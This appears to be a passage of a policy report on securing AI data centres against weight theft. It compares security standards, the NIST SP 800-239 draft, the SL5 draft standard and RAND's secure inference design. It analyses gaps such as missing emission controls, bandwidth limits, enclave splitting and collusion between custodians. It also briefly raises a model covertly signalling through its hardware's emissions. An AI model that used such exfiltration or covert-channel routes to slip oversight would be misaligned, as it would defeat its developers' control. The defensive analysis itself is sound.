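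Construction next to a working hall may need more people than repairs do. Workers who enter an operating SCIF need clearance or an escort, but a solid barrier between the building site and the secure area can remove that requirement. A developer that wants to expand could therefore build its data centre as separate halls, each with its own walls and entrance, and finish and inspect each hall before putting any weights in it. This is harder in a shared building, because pipes and cables that serve other areas should not run through a SCIF without special approval, and moving a landlord's cooling pipes may cost more than building the new wall.

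## Data centre security standards and the 2026 NIST draft

Most of the buildings that hold AI models are commercial data centres, and few resemble a secure government room. A developer that rents space in one usually judges its security from an outside auditor's certificate or report. The standards used in these audits cover doors, visitors and staff, but they were written for ordinary business computing.

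### What auditors check

ISO 27001, the best-known international standard for managing information security, leaves most choices to the company, so two certified companies can have very different physical security. Each company lists its own risks, picks measures to address them and justifies leaving out any of 93 reference controls, 14 of which are physical. An auditor then checks that the company follows its own plan, with a follow-up check every year and a full audit every three years.

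The guidance that accompanies ISO 27001 suggests keeping cameras and recorders out of secure areas and considering shielding against radio emissions, but a company can decide that it needs neither. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity doesn't mention radio shielding, according to *electromagnetic security a critical requirement for modern data centres*, a brochure from APC Technology Group, which sells such protection.

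SOC 2 is an accountant's report on a company's controls. A type 1 report covers their design on a single date, and a type 2 report covers whether they worked over several months. To test door access, for example, the accountant might pick some former employees and check that their badges stopped working when they left. A company that rents its servers can leave the provider's building out of its own report, so a customer who wants to know about the guards there has to ask for the provider's report too.

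ISO/IEC 22237 and TIA-942 cover the building itself. ISO/IEC 22237 sorts areas into four protection classes. Anyone may enter the first, while the fourth is limited to named employees who need to be there and the people they escort. TIA-942, from a US trade association, also has four levels, but they mainly measure how well a site keeps running when equipment fails, so a top rating reflects backup equipment such as generators more than protection against spies.

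FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services. It draws on SP 800-53, a catalogue of more than a thousand security controls from the standards agency NIST. NIST groups the controls into low, moderate and high baselines according to how much harm a breach would do.

| Standard | Doors | Visitors | Devices | Staff | Attacker it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 27001 | Perimeter and entry controls that the company chose | Usually a log and an escort | Rules for storage media; recorders only in guidance | Background checks in proportion to risk | Whoever the company's risk assessment names |
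| SOC 2 | Entry for authorised people only | Whatever procedure the company describes | Wiping of media before disposal | Hiring and training procedures | None in particular |
| ISO/IEC 22237 | Four classes of area | Escorts in the more protected classes | Little | Permission for each area | An unauthorised person trying to get in |
| TIA-942 | More cameras and stricter entry at higher ratings | Controlled entrances | Little | Guards at higher ratings | Intruders, but mostly accidents and breakdowns |
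| FedRAMP | Guards or entry systems, with logs | Escorts where needed; records kept for at least a year | Limits on removable storage | Screening before access | No named attacker; levels depend on harm |

A certified data centre probably has most of the guards, cameras, badge readers and visitor logs that RAND lists at SL2, a level meant to stop one capable professional with $10,000, but it may have nothing that would stop a state. According to NIST's guidance on the baselines, they do not fully address insiders or persistent, well-resourced attackers.

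The full SP 800-53 catalogue includes controls for several of the attacks described in earlier sections, but even the high baseline omits those controls.

| Measure | Control | In NIST's high baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled entrances | PE-3 | Yes |
| Visitor records | PE-8 | Yes |
| Staff screening | PS-3 | Yes |
| Limits on removable storage | MP-7 | Yes |
| Protection against radio emissions | PE-19 | No |
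| Bug sweeps | RA-6 | No |
| Disabling unneeded ports | SC-41 | No |
| Limits on cameras and microphones in sensitive areas | SC-42 | No |
| Test break-ins at the building | CA-8(3) | No |

RAND suggests bug sweeps and closed USB ports at SL3. NIST's high baseline requires neither, so a site that met only that baseline would miss SL3 on both. An organisation can choose to add these controls, but an auditor who checks the baseline will not ask for them.

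### A draft based on supercomputing

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. Guo and Tomlinson's draft, which NIST published on 27 July 2026 as SP 800-239, is a first step towards them. It compares AI data centres with supercomputing centres, which also join thousands of processors into one machine. NIST had already divided supercomputing centres into the four zones the draft uses (computing, storage, access and management) and adapted SP 800-53's moderate baseline for them.

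Most of the differences between AI data centres and supercomputers make AI data centres harder to defend. Supercomputers mainly run scientific simulations, while an AI data centre may also answer requests from the public. Its access zone therefore needs a gateway that checks requests and sends them to the right servers. The storage zone exchanges more data with outside systems, and the management zone has more users and activity to monitor. Guo and Tomlinson suggest that some high-security sites could limit the rate at which data enters and leaves, but they give no figure, while RAND's SL5 limit is 50 gigabytes a month.

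According to Guo and Tomlinson, hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, and one failure can halt a training run that lasts several weeks. They treat these failures as a reliability and monitoring problem, but the repairs also matter for physical security.

Some developers train one model across several data centres. Microsoft, for instance, links its sites with dedicated optical fibre. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers could intercept the traffic between sites. A company can't guard hundreds of kilometres of cable the way it guards a building, so it has to rely on encryption to protect that traffic.

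The draft covers 14 threats and challenges, from faulty chips that miscalculate without warning to attacks on firmware, the low-level software that starts a machine. Several involve people or equipment on site. Insiders could steal or sabotage models, and tenants of a shared data centre could tamper with the infrastructure or attack its power and cooling. Suppliers could ship altered hardware. Guo and Tomlinson think this risk has grown because demand for AI equipment has produced a concentrated and poorly secured supply chain. They also count AI agents, programs that act with some independence, as insiders. Agents may have permission to copy files, although they can't physically remove drives.

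Guo and Tomlinson recommend mostly digital remedies, including extensive logging, hardware that verifies software before it runs, and "zero trust", which means checking every user and device continuously instead of trusting anything already on the network. They also want a person to approve critical actions. Their example is preventing the release of the wrong model to customers, but a developer could apply the same rule to copying weights.

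The draft doesn't cover site perimeters, buildings, power and cooling systems, supply chains or personnel, and NIST plans to address them in a separate initiative. It therefore doesn't set rules for doors, visitors or escorts. It also doesn't discuss phones or other personal devices, and it mentions side channels only in connection with shared machines and management controllers, not radio emissions that an antenna could pick up.

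The draft leaves out building security, which weakens one of its main recommendations. Guo and Tomlinson recommend confidential computing as a protection even against the data centre's operator, but the TEE.fail and DDRop attacks defeated it once someone had opened the server. Confidential computing therefore depends on building security, and a reader who adopts the draft on its own could easily miss this.

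### Comments and the missing half

NIST accepted comments on the July draft until 25 September. The document history lists no other version, and NIST does not appear to have published the comments. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), observed that the draft describes security as a responsibility shared by operators, tenants and model owners but puts more of the work on operators. The firm urged companies to ask NIST for enough flexibility. It has an interest in this because its clients would have to pay for strict rules, but a rule that suits a dedicated training site may still be a poor fit for a rented rack.

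Work on the physical half has at least begun. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026) announced an online workshop for 22 and 23 July, organised with the US military's supercomputing programme. Its topics included construction, physical security and personnel. The agenda (NIST, 2026) lists talks on a RAND standard for SL3, on the SL5 draft's additions to SP 800-53, and on adapting the government's SCIF rules to AI work areas, including protection against radio emissions. Tomlinson was due to present a framework for a broader AI data centre standard. However, workshop talks are far from being NIST requirements, and NIST's draft gives no date for the companion document.

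### Where two gap reports agree

*Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) criticised policymakers for mostly treating AI data centres like any others. Two think tanks have since examined what existing standards lack. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared widely used standards, including SP 800-53, ISO 27001 and SOC 2, with the needs of a data centre where one owner trains frontier models. IAPS drew on interviews and other input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security.

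Both conclude that no standard exists specifically for AI data centres. They also agree that attackers could exploit management networks and hardware suppliers, that model weights need special protection, and that operators pay too little attention to emissions. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that, outside classified sites, data centre standards rarely require enough protection against emissions, which fits the absence of PE-19 from the high baseline.

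The Foundation's most important technical point is that traffic inside the cluster is hard to monitor. Companies traditionally inspect data as it enters or leaves the building, but during training most traffic flows between accelerators. It often moves too fast for ordinary monitoring tools, and the network may have no place to install them. Someone who plugged a device into that part of the network might therefore face fewer checks than the intruders at the bank in Indonesia, who worked on an ordinary office-style network. This makes it more important to control who can reach the cables.

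Checkpoints are another gap in the standards. Each one is a portable copy of the model, so the operator has to protect or delete them all, including those on drives that technicians replace. A cluster that saved a checkpoint every three hours for 90 days would produce 720 of them. Standards written for databases generally require backups, but the Foundation finds that these standards do not adequately cover who may read or alter a checkpoint.

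IAPS puts more weight on economics. A company that loses its model does not bear all the harm to national security or to its competitors, so it will tend to spend less on security than the public would want. Retrofitting protection is also harder and more expensive than designing it in, and operators are building quickly. This is a good argument for setting rules soon, though rules set before anyone has tested the measures could entrench the wrong ones.

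The two proposals differ on how to begin. The Foundation would start from SP 800-53's high baseline and add an overlay, a set of changes for one kind of system. In the meantime, it wants operators to treat checkpoint storage and management networks as some of their most sensitive systems, and to prepare plans for incidents such as weight theft. IAPS wants a new standard introduced in phases, starting with today's best practice and building up to protection against state attackers. An overlay could serve as the first phase, so the proposals are easy to combine.

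IAPS also recommends that governments fund research into secure supply chains, ways to prevent the theft of model weights, and chips that resist side-channel attacks. It says governments should identify which data centre components come from China and move production to more trusted places. They should also share information about incidents and near misses with AI companies, most of which have no duty to report them. IAPS cites OpenAI, which did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it believed the attacker was acting alone.

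Agreement between the reports makes the gaps credible, but it doesn't show how likely an attack through any of them is. The Foundation compared documents, and IAPS relied largely on expert opinion. The Foundation also assumed one owner and one tenant, so its analysis doesn't address other customers in the same building, whereas Guo and Tomlinson discuss shared buildings at some length.

### What the law requires

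Very few laws specify how AI developers must protect their buildings. The EU's AI Act comes closest, requiring companies with the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect both the model and "the physical infrastructure of the model". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply.

| Rule | Force | Physical or insider terms | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
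| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding | Adequate protection for the model and its physical infrastructure | European Commission; fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice, security chapter | Voluntary | Limited entry, site inspections, background checks | European Commission, when it assesses whether signatories comply with the Act |
| California's SB 53 | Binding on large developers | A published account of how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders | California's attorney general; up to $1 million per violation |
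| US defence authorisation act for 2026, section 1513 | Binding on the Defense Department | A security framework that covers physical security and insiders | The department, once it writes the terms into contracts |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary for developers | Protection against insider risk when the government gets early access | The agencies that run the scheme |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Voluntary | None reported | Nobody |

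Under the code, a developer should let only necessary staff and visitors into its data centres and other sensitive workplaces, and should regularly inspect these sites for unauthorised people and devices. It should also run background checks on employees and contractors who could access unreleased weights. These are the most concrete physical measures in the table. They would apply to a meeting room with a hidden recorder if the developer counted the room as a sensitive workplace.

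A draft of the code asked for protection equivalent to RAND's SL3. The final version lets each developer choose its security goal, provided it covers insiders, attackers outside government and anyone else the developer expects. A developer that does not expect a state to attack could therefore set a lower goal. The security commitment also does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption is sensible because a thief would have little reason to steal the weaker model, but the developer's training methods may still be worth stealing.

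SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them decide how strong their security should be. They must report a theft of weights only if it results in death or injury, so the state might never learn of a quiet theft by a foreign intelligence service. Signatories to the EU code promise to report a theft of weights within five days of learning about it, whether or not it has hurt anyone.

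US federal measures so far cover government purchases or ask for cooperation. The June order, as printed in the Federal Register (2026), makes it national policy to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". Its first deadlines were for improving the security of the government's own systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA the main roles in setting up secure deployment of frontier models.

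Developers who join that scheme give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* quotes the condition that this access must meet appropriate "insider-risk" requirements, among others. The condition is necessary because the scheme adds government staff to the people who could leak a model. Whether it is enough depends on rules the order leaves to the agencies, and on whether officials receive the weights or only use the model through the developer's servers.

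The September accord does not fill the gap. President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA agreed to internal controls, internal checks on those controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes controls on what models can do and whether they hack other systems, but none on model theft or building security. None of the four measures would apply to a thief running a stolen copy. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

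Trump also signed an order that day replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump's science adviser has 60 days to draft a legal definition. The definition would matter for security only if later rules used it to set their scope. A separate proposal might do more for data centres. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report's recommendation that the government treat AI like power or water, with CISA leading the protection of models and data centres. This designation would give companies access to federal services and tools, but would not by itself require them to adopt security measures.

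### Paperwork and purchasing power

Critics often complain, with good reason, that certificates measure paperwork. A company pays its own auditor, often chooses which sites the audit covers and may write the procedures the auditor checks. Google's cloud business held an ISO 27001 certificate throughout the year in which Linwei Ding uploaded its files, although the certificate may not have covered every system he used.

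Sampling also misses things. Suppose 200 people left a company last year and five of them still have working badges. An auditor who checks 25 leavers at random has about a 51 per cent chance of picking none of the five. Comparing the complete staff and badge lists would find all five within minutes. However, even a thorough check of the visitor log won't find visitors whom nobody recorded.

The argument for certificates is that buyers cannot demand good security until somebody has defined it. IAPS argues that a standard would let governments set conditions for purchases and exports, and let companies prove their security to investors, insurers and customers. Wiley Rein points out that SP 800-53 began as guidance, but government contractors now have to follow it. SP 800-239 is voluntary for private companies today, but it could become a requirement in the same way.

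A contract can also make a supplier legally liable for what it says about its security. In 2024, Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million to settle allegations that it had not met NIST security requirements in contracts with the Defense Department and NASA. The risk of paying for a false statement gives suppliers more reason to check their physical security. There is less evidence that insurers will have the same effect. A payout would not recover stolen weights, and although insurers can price burglary from thousands of past claims, they have almost no record of stolen frontier models.

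Governments can use their purchasing power to enforce only the controls that the standard contains. If they required today's high baseline, data centres would improve their visitor records but still have no duty to look for hidden surveillance devices. A better overlay would add the missing controls, including unannounced attempts to get into the building. An auditor might find that a borrowed badge is enough to reach the server cage, which a review of policy documents would not reveal. A developer large enough to bargain with its landlord can write escorts, device bans, test break-ins and prompt notice of intrusions into the lease without waiting for NIST.

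## Two designs meant to withstand a state: the SL5 draft standard and RAND's secure inference data centre

Two documents from 2026 describe designs, not yet built, for protecting models against a well-resourced state, an attacker that NIST's baselines do not fully address. The SL5 draft standard sets rules for the buildings, networks and staff of a developer that wants to train and study its most valuable models. RAND's secure inference data centre would only run finished models, and its users would give up far more convenience than under SL5.

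### Who wrote the SL5 draft, and when it should be ready

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues released version 0.1 of the draft in March 2026. They work on a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit. Thiergart leads the project with Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* reports about 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI companies, chip suppliers and data centre operators.

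The SL5 draft standard assumes the strongest attacker on RAND's scale, about 1,000 experts who spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation. It is meant to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and to let a developer switch to it within three to six months of deciding to.

Version 0.1 of the SL5 draft standard covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as building a shielded hall or getting a chip maker to change a design. It leaves out measures that a company could still put in place within six months, such as a new visitor policy. The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53 and includes some controls that SP 800-53's high baseline omits, such as protection against radio emissions. It defers measures aimed specifically at misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend.

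### From the street to the chip

Someone coming in from the street would reach a fence, then the building's entrance controls, then a controlled area around the protected rooms. Each layer gives guards another chance to notice an intruder. The protected rooms, called Red Zones, follow the government's rules for SCIFs and have no windows unless a safety code requires them.

Any computer that can reach protected models or secrets over the network has to be in a Red Zone, so researchers can't log in from home or an ordinary desk.

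People enter through a vestibule with two interlocking doors, whose inner door stays shut until the outer one has closed. Sensors check that only one person is inside, and that person needs more than a badge to get through. This would make it much harder to lend a badge, as Linwei Ding allegedly did at Google. Wireless devices, microphones and video-conferencing equipment are banned, and staff remove or disable the wireless parts of any computer they bring in.

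The racks that run the most valuable models have their own metal enclosures, which should weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, to a ten-billionth of their power, at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. The room already has shielding, so the enclosures mainly protect against a receiver inside the room, such as a device that a technician left behind. Thiergart and colleagues also worry that an advanced model could vary its hardware's emissions to send messages out. A developer with a limited budget could reasonably leave these racks until late, since radio emissions threaten keys more than weights. The draft leaves open whether the enclosures need the full 100 decibels.

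Where a cable connects two sites, the developer installs two encryption devices in a row at each end, from different manufacturers, so that a hidden flaw in one does not expose the data. Traffic from the systems that hold weights must also run through a protected conduit whenever it leaves a Red Zone, whereas the SCIF rules require this only for unencrypted traffic. A conduit is practical between two buildings on a campus but hardly between two cities. If the rule covers a model's answers sent to a distant office, researchers would have to work beside the data centre, and Thiergart said in 2025 that engineers would not want to move to the desert. A later version therefore needs to settle whether the rule covers those answers.

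The accelerators should resist an attacker who already controls the rest of the server. They would block the main processor from reading their memory, encrypt the links between them and run only software with a valid signature. An attacker might still chain many approved, individually harmless operations into a way of copying weights out. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a stricter chip that can run only the few instructions needed for inference and has no general command for copying data. Chip makers have to build such features into the silicon, so a developer must ask for them long before the chips are on sale.

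### The slow way out

All the protected computers are on a network with no internet connection. Data from outside first goes to a physically separate staging area, where software scans it for malicious code and material meant to manipulate a model. A person reviews what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that today's detection methods are not good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

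The weights are kept in Weight Enclaves, which are smaller networks inside this one. Only systems that need direct access to the weights belong there, for example to train a model, run it or study its internal workings. Nobody may write and run code interactively in an enclave. Each program has to pass tests and get a cryptographic signature before it runs there. If that takes a day, an experiment that needs ten corrections takes two working weeks. In the rest of the network, researchers can run unreviewed code in confined environments and send requests to the model in the enclave.

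The model's answers leave the enclave over a connection with a physical speed limit. An intruder who controls every computer inside still can't make the hardware send faster. The draft sets no figure, but a developer can calculate one by deciding how long a theft should take:

rate = size / time

For a terabyte of weights and a year, this gives

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 254,000 bits per second

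A limit of 254 kilobits per second lets out about ten pages of text a second, which is plenty for people who read the answers themselves. At four bytes per token, it is also enough for about 80 AI agents each writing 100 tokens per second, but a developer using thousands of agents for research would hit the limit immediately. Thiergart and colleagues suggest moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, or deleting the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves. RAND's earlier limit of 50 gigabytes a month is stricter, at an average of 152 kilobits per second.

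A year may be too optimistic, because a compressed copy a tenth of the size would get out in about 37 days. The draft also lets a developer keep the same model in several enclaves, and a thief who controlled ten of them could send a different tenth of the weights from each, which would also take about 37 days. For a compressed copy to take a year to get out through ten enclaves, the developer would have to limit each one to 2.5 kilobits per second, or a page of text every nine seconds. It therefore makes sense to have few enclaves and to set one limit for all of them together.

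The limit doesn't protect encryption keys, which is a weakness because transfers too large for the connection travel on encrypted drives. The draft therefore puts the keys in a separate part of the accelerator that the main processor can't read.

Each enclave must be in a single facility and must not have a direct network connection to another enclave, so a developer could not train a protected model across data centres linked by optical fibre, as some companies now do with their models. Couriers could carry drives between sites, but accelerators working on the same training run usually have to exchange results far more often than couriers could deliver them. Thiergart and colleagues list distributed training as a key open question.

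### Five levels of staff

The draft gives every position a sensitivity level from 1, for ordinary company systems, to 5, for the custodians of the weights. All staff fill in a private version of the long questionnaire that the US government uses for security clearances. The table shows what the higher levels add.

| Sensitivity level | Main checks and obligations |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Confidentiality agreement; periodic checks of criminal records and computer accounts |
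| 3 | Duty to report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Interviews with the employee and referees; advance notice of travel; a second person's approval for sensitive actions |
| 5 | Intensive monitoring of work on the most protected systems; restrictions after leaving the company |

Staff at level 1 repeat their screening every 18 months, and those at level 5 every 13 months. This is surprisingly infrequent for the custodians, because RAND suggested every six months for people with access to weights at SL3. Monitoring between checks makes up for some of the difference.

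Only people at level 5 may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be there at all times, a rule known as two-person integrity. Vendors and level 4 employees need a level 5 escort throughout their visit. Operations on the weights need approval from two people, including at least one custodian. The developer can enforce this by splitting a key so that neither person's half works alone.

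These rules fit a server hall better than a research office. Since every computer with access to protected secrets has to be in a Red Zone, a researcher at level 4 would need an escort all day. The alternative is to promote hundreds of researchers to level 5, which defeats the purpose of having a small group of custodians. Repairs also increase the number of custodians needed, since sending two to each repair takes twice as much staff time as sending one escort.

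A second person also offers less protection against a state that can recruit both. Suppose a spy agency has recruited two of a site's 20 custodians, and a computer picks a random pair for each of 250 shifts a year. The two recruits have about a 73 per cent chance of sharing at least one shift. Rotation prevents them from arranging to work together every night, but they may need only one shared shift. It would help to require approval from someone who is not on the shift and cannot see which colleagues are asking.

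### The limits of private vetting

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting may not be enough against the attacker they assume. A company can interview referees and search records it can legally access, but it can't look up an applicant in an intelligence agency's files. RAND's experts gave a leading state a more than 80 per cent chance of getting a trained agent hired at an average technology company. A longer questionnaire seems unlikely to catch an agent whose false history a government has spent years preparing.

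The draft mentions classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements and new laws as ways to get the government's help. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, go further, arguing that Washington must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. This argument is strongest for vetting, because the government has information that no company can buy.

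Thiergart considers the US government's clearance process too slow for the AI industry and points out that many of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens. A developer that accepted only citizens would lose people it can't easily replace. The draft still leaves open how to give foreign applicants an equivalent check and whether its monitoring is feasible under the privacy laws of California and Illinois. California's law is especially important because OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco.

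A data centre's location may also limit what a government can do. IAPS expects energy shortages and permit delays to push many AI data centres outside the West, where US agencies would find it harder to investigate guards and technicians.

### RAND's data centre for finished models

In her 2025 talk, Thiergart asked whether inference could continue at SL5 or whether a developer would have to shut the model away. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a building where inference could continue under tight restrictions. The design is for models that have finished training.

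RAND researchers had been working on similar ideas for months. In March, Comer, who works at RAND, and Young explained in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026) how they had planned an AI data centre to resist a state. Their choices closely resemble the August design. They started with the losses the owner could not accept, rather than a list of attacks, and then removed every step and feature they could do without. They saw limited benefit in the usual approach of adding controls to general-purpose computers.

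Partitioning divides the system so that an attacker who breaks into one part gains little. For example, the machines that receive requests never need to hold the weights. RAND calls for mathematical proof that the protocols for passing data between parts work as intended. Engineers can prove this only for fairly simple components, which is a good reason to leave features out. A proof also covers only the design and the assumptions behind it, so it does not protect against a bribed technician who adds a cable. Partitioning also limits what the model can do for users, because with so few connections it could not browse the web for them or work in their online accounts.

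A data diode is a link that carries data in only one direction. It is typically an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other, so the receiving side can't send anything back. A service that answers questions needs one diode for requests and another for answers. An attacker can't send weights out through the incoming diode, whatever software they install, but the outgoing diode carries any data it is given, including pieces of a stolen file or answers that might have weights hidden inside them. The outgoing diode therefore needs further checks and preferably a speed limit like the one in the SL5 draft.

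Ordinary internet connections rely on the receiver to confirm what has arrived, which a diode prevents. The sender can repeat the data instead. If one block in 100 gets lost and the losses are independent, sending everything three times reduces the loss to one block in a million but triples the traffic. If a request still goes missing, the user finds out only when no answer comes.

The software is fixed when the building opens and accepts no updates, so an attacker can't disguise malicious code as one. But known faults also stay in place, and so does the model. To install a better model, the operator would presumably have to stop the service and repeat the inspection. Developers release new models every few months, so users would often be working with an old one.

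Comer and Young also restricted the goods that enter the building and kept the number of people on site to a minimum. This removes many of the opportunities for attack described in earlier sections, including the contractor with a replacement memory module, but it also means that broken machines stay broken for longer. If 5 per cent of accelerators failed each year and nobody repaired them, the building would still have 95 per cent of its chips after a year. However, a large model needs several chips to work together, and if the chips worked in fixed groups of eight, only about 66 per cent of the groups would be complete (0.95^8). Spare chips in each group would help, as would software that can form new groups, although that software would also have to be proved correct.

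RAND recommends these data centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Emergency response is a poor fit if users have to tolerate delays and interruptions, as Comer and Young assumed in March. A rescue team can't wait until morning for a report the way an intelligence analyst can. Emergency planners could still use such a model to prepare for disasters.

### How the two designs compare

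| | SL5 draft | RAND's data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Developing, training and running a company's most valuable models | Running trained models for a few users with exceptional security needs |
| People on site | Custodians, and researchers who need access to protected systems | As few as possible |
| Repairs | Vendors come in with an escort | Few visits and few spare parts from outside |
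| Updates | New code enters an enclave after tests and a signature | Software stays fixed |
| Research that remains possible | Training, fine-tuning and study of the weights in an enclave; freer experiments outside it | Questions to the finished model, but little work on the model itself |
| Hardware | Needs security features that current accelerators lack | Proven technologies, according to RAND |

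A developer could use both designs by training a model under the SL5 draft's rules, then carrying a copy on an encrypted drive to a data centre like the one RAND describes. The second site would be easier to defend because less happens there, but the developer would have two places to protect, and a thief could choose the weaker one.

### Would anyone accept this much isolation?

In an online debate about RAND's 2024 measures, one former security professional predicted that nobody would ever adopt them. In this critic's experience, organisations that ask for the highest security refuse the isolation it requires, install something weaker and call it equivalent. The critic also thought RAND had left out many standard espionage techniques, and doubted that any measures could protect a file in regular use for two years against a state that made stealing it a top priority.

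The opposing side in that debate wanted an 80 to 90 per cent chance that such an operation would not succeed within two years. If the risk is constant, that allows a chance of theft of between 0.4 and 0.9 per cent a month. This target is demanding, and one company reaching it would not be enough, because a state that wants a frontier model can try several developers. If five developers each had an 85 per cent chance of keeping their weights, and the outcomes were independent, the chance that all five would keep them would be only 44 per cent.

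RAND largely accepts the point about adoption, since its design is for a few special uses and not for general business. The SL5 project addresses it by letting a company build the rooms and order the chips now, keep working normally, and impose the full rules only when it thinks a model is dangerous or valuable enough. The draft also allows less risky models outside the enclaves, so a developer could protect its best internal model this way and continue to sell access to its other models.

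Thiergart agreed in 2025 that copying government practice would not work, and said that strict compartments would make research prohibitively slow. Thiergart proposed adapting government methods where possible and inventing new ones where necessary, and also suggested offering cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules to companies that reach a high security level. These rewards would address the critic's objection more directly than any technical measure, because they would give companies a commercial reason to accept the inconvenience.

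The warning about weaker substitutes is still serious. Under the SL5 draft, the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies the building, and that person works for a company that may have billions of dollars depending on the result. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. An outside inspector with the power to refuse certification would be a clear improvement.

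The complaint about missing espionage techniques is harder to judge, because the critic did not name any. The SL5 draft has gaps that fit the description. For example, it has no separate control for bug sweeps, although a later version could add one, since sweeps don't take years to prepare. The drafters' broader answer is that security can make theft far more expensive even if it can't rule it out. This is a sound reason to build better defences, but it is weaker support for the SL5 label, which implies that most such thefts would plausibly fail.

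The sources also disagree about hardware. RAND maintains that its data centres could be built today with proven technologies. *AI Security Priorities*, from July 2026, treats tamper resistance against the strongest states as unfinished research and reports that leading firms estimate it will take 18 months to four years to develop. It notes that FIPS 140-3, the US standard for encryption hardware, was not written explicitly with such attackers in mind. The SL5 draft nevertheless relies on that standard for the encryption devices between sites.

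Both views can be right if RAND's building relies on keeping attackers away from the chips, while tamper-resistant hardware would have to withstand attackers who reach them. The SL5 draft calls for both kinds of protection. Counting from July 2026, the estimates imply that the hardware would be ready between early 2028 and mid-2030, so the project will miss its target of 2028 or 2029 if development takes as long as the slowest estimates.

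### What developers can test now

According to a profile of one of the SL5 project's researchers on the website of MATS, a research training programme, the team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers. RAND also recommends starting on detailed designs and prototypes. The profile says more than 100 security specialists have contributed to the SL5 project, a higher number than the project's own page gives.

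The bandwidth limit is among the easiest measures to try. A developer could put one research team behind a 254-kilobit connection for a month and record which work slows or stops. A second team could try to get a dummy file the size of the weights past the limit. Neither test needs a new building or chip, and the first would measure the productivity loss that both sides now argue about from experience.

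Testers can also use a mock site to check whether the vestibule stops two people from entering together, and to measure how long guards take to respond, how much signal escapes from a shielded rack and how often a data diode loses requests. As the draft recommends, buyers can test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery to check that the chips reject unsigned code and block the main processor from accessing their memory. Those tests can cover only the features that chip makers already offer.

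Vetting is much harder to test. A company can have actors apply with invented careers and see whether its screening exposes them, but it can't give them the documents, references and years of preparation that a state can. It also never learns how many real agents it has missed.

Mock break-ins have a similar problem with numbers. If five teams try to reach the weights and all fail, the site may still be weak, because five failures in a row would happen about 5 per cent of the time even if each attempt had a 45 per cent chance of success. The teams would also have perhaps a few weeks and a small budget, while the assumed attacker has years and a billion dollars. Thiergart has called for US intelligence agencies to do some of this testing. They know more than a private company about how a state would attempt a break-in, but they may not want to use their best methods where the company's staff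 can watch.

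## What frontier developers have committed to

Nobody has yet built either of the designs meant to withstand attacks by a state, so the security of today's models depends on what their developers already do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes that every policy it covers commits the developer to protecting weights from increasingly sophisticated thieves as models become more dangerous. A company could keep that commitment largely through network security, so the commitment is weak evidence of physical measures, such as those covering doors, meeting rooms and cleaners.

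The EU's voluntary code of practice is more specific, since it calls for limited entry, site inspections and background checks. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025. xAI, now the AI division of SpaceX, signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains those measures. Meta refused to sign.

### Offices and former intelligence officers

Developers have good reason not to publish details of their office security, so much of what outsiders know comes from the press and the courts. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation from 24 November. OpenAI reportedly walls off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park, California, that other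 staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

The Ding case revealed that Google used badge checks and software to detect uploads of confidential information, and Ding allegedly got around both. All these accounts describe practices rather than commitments, so a company could remove its turnstiles without breaking a promise.

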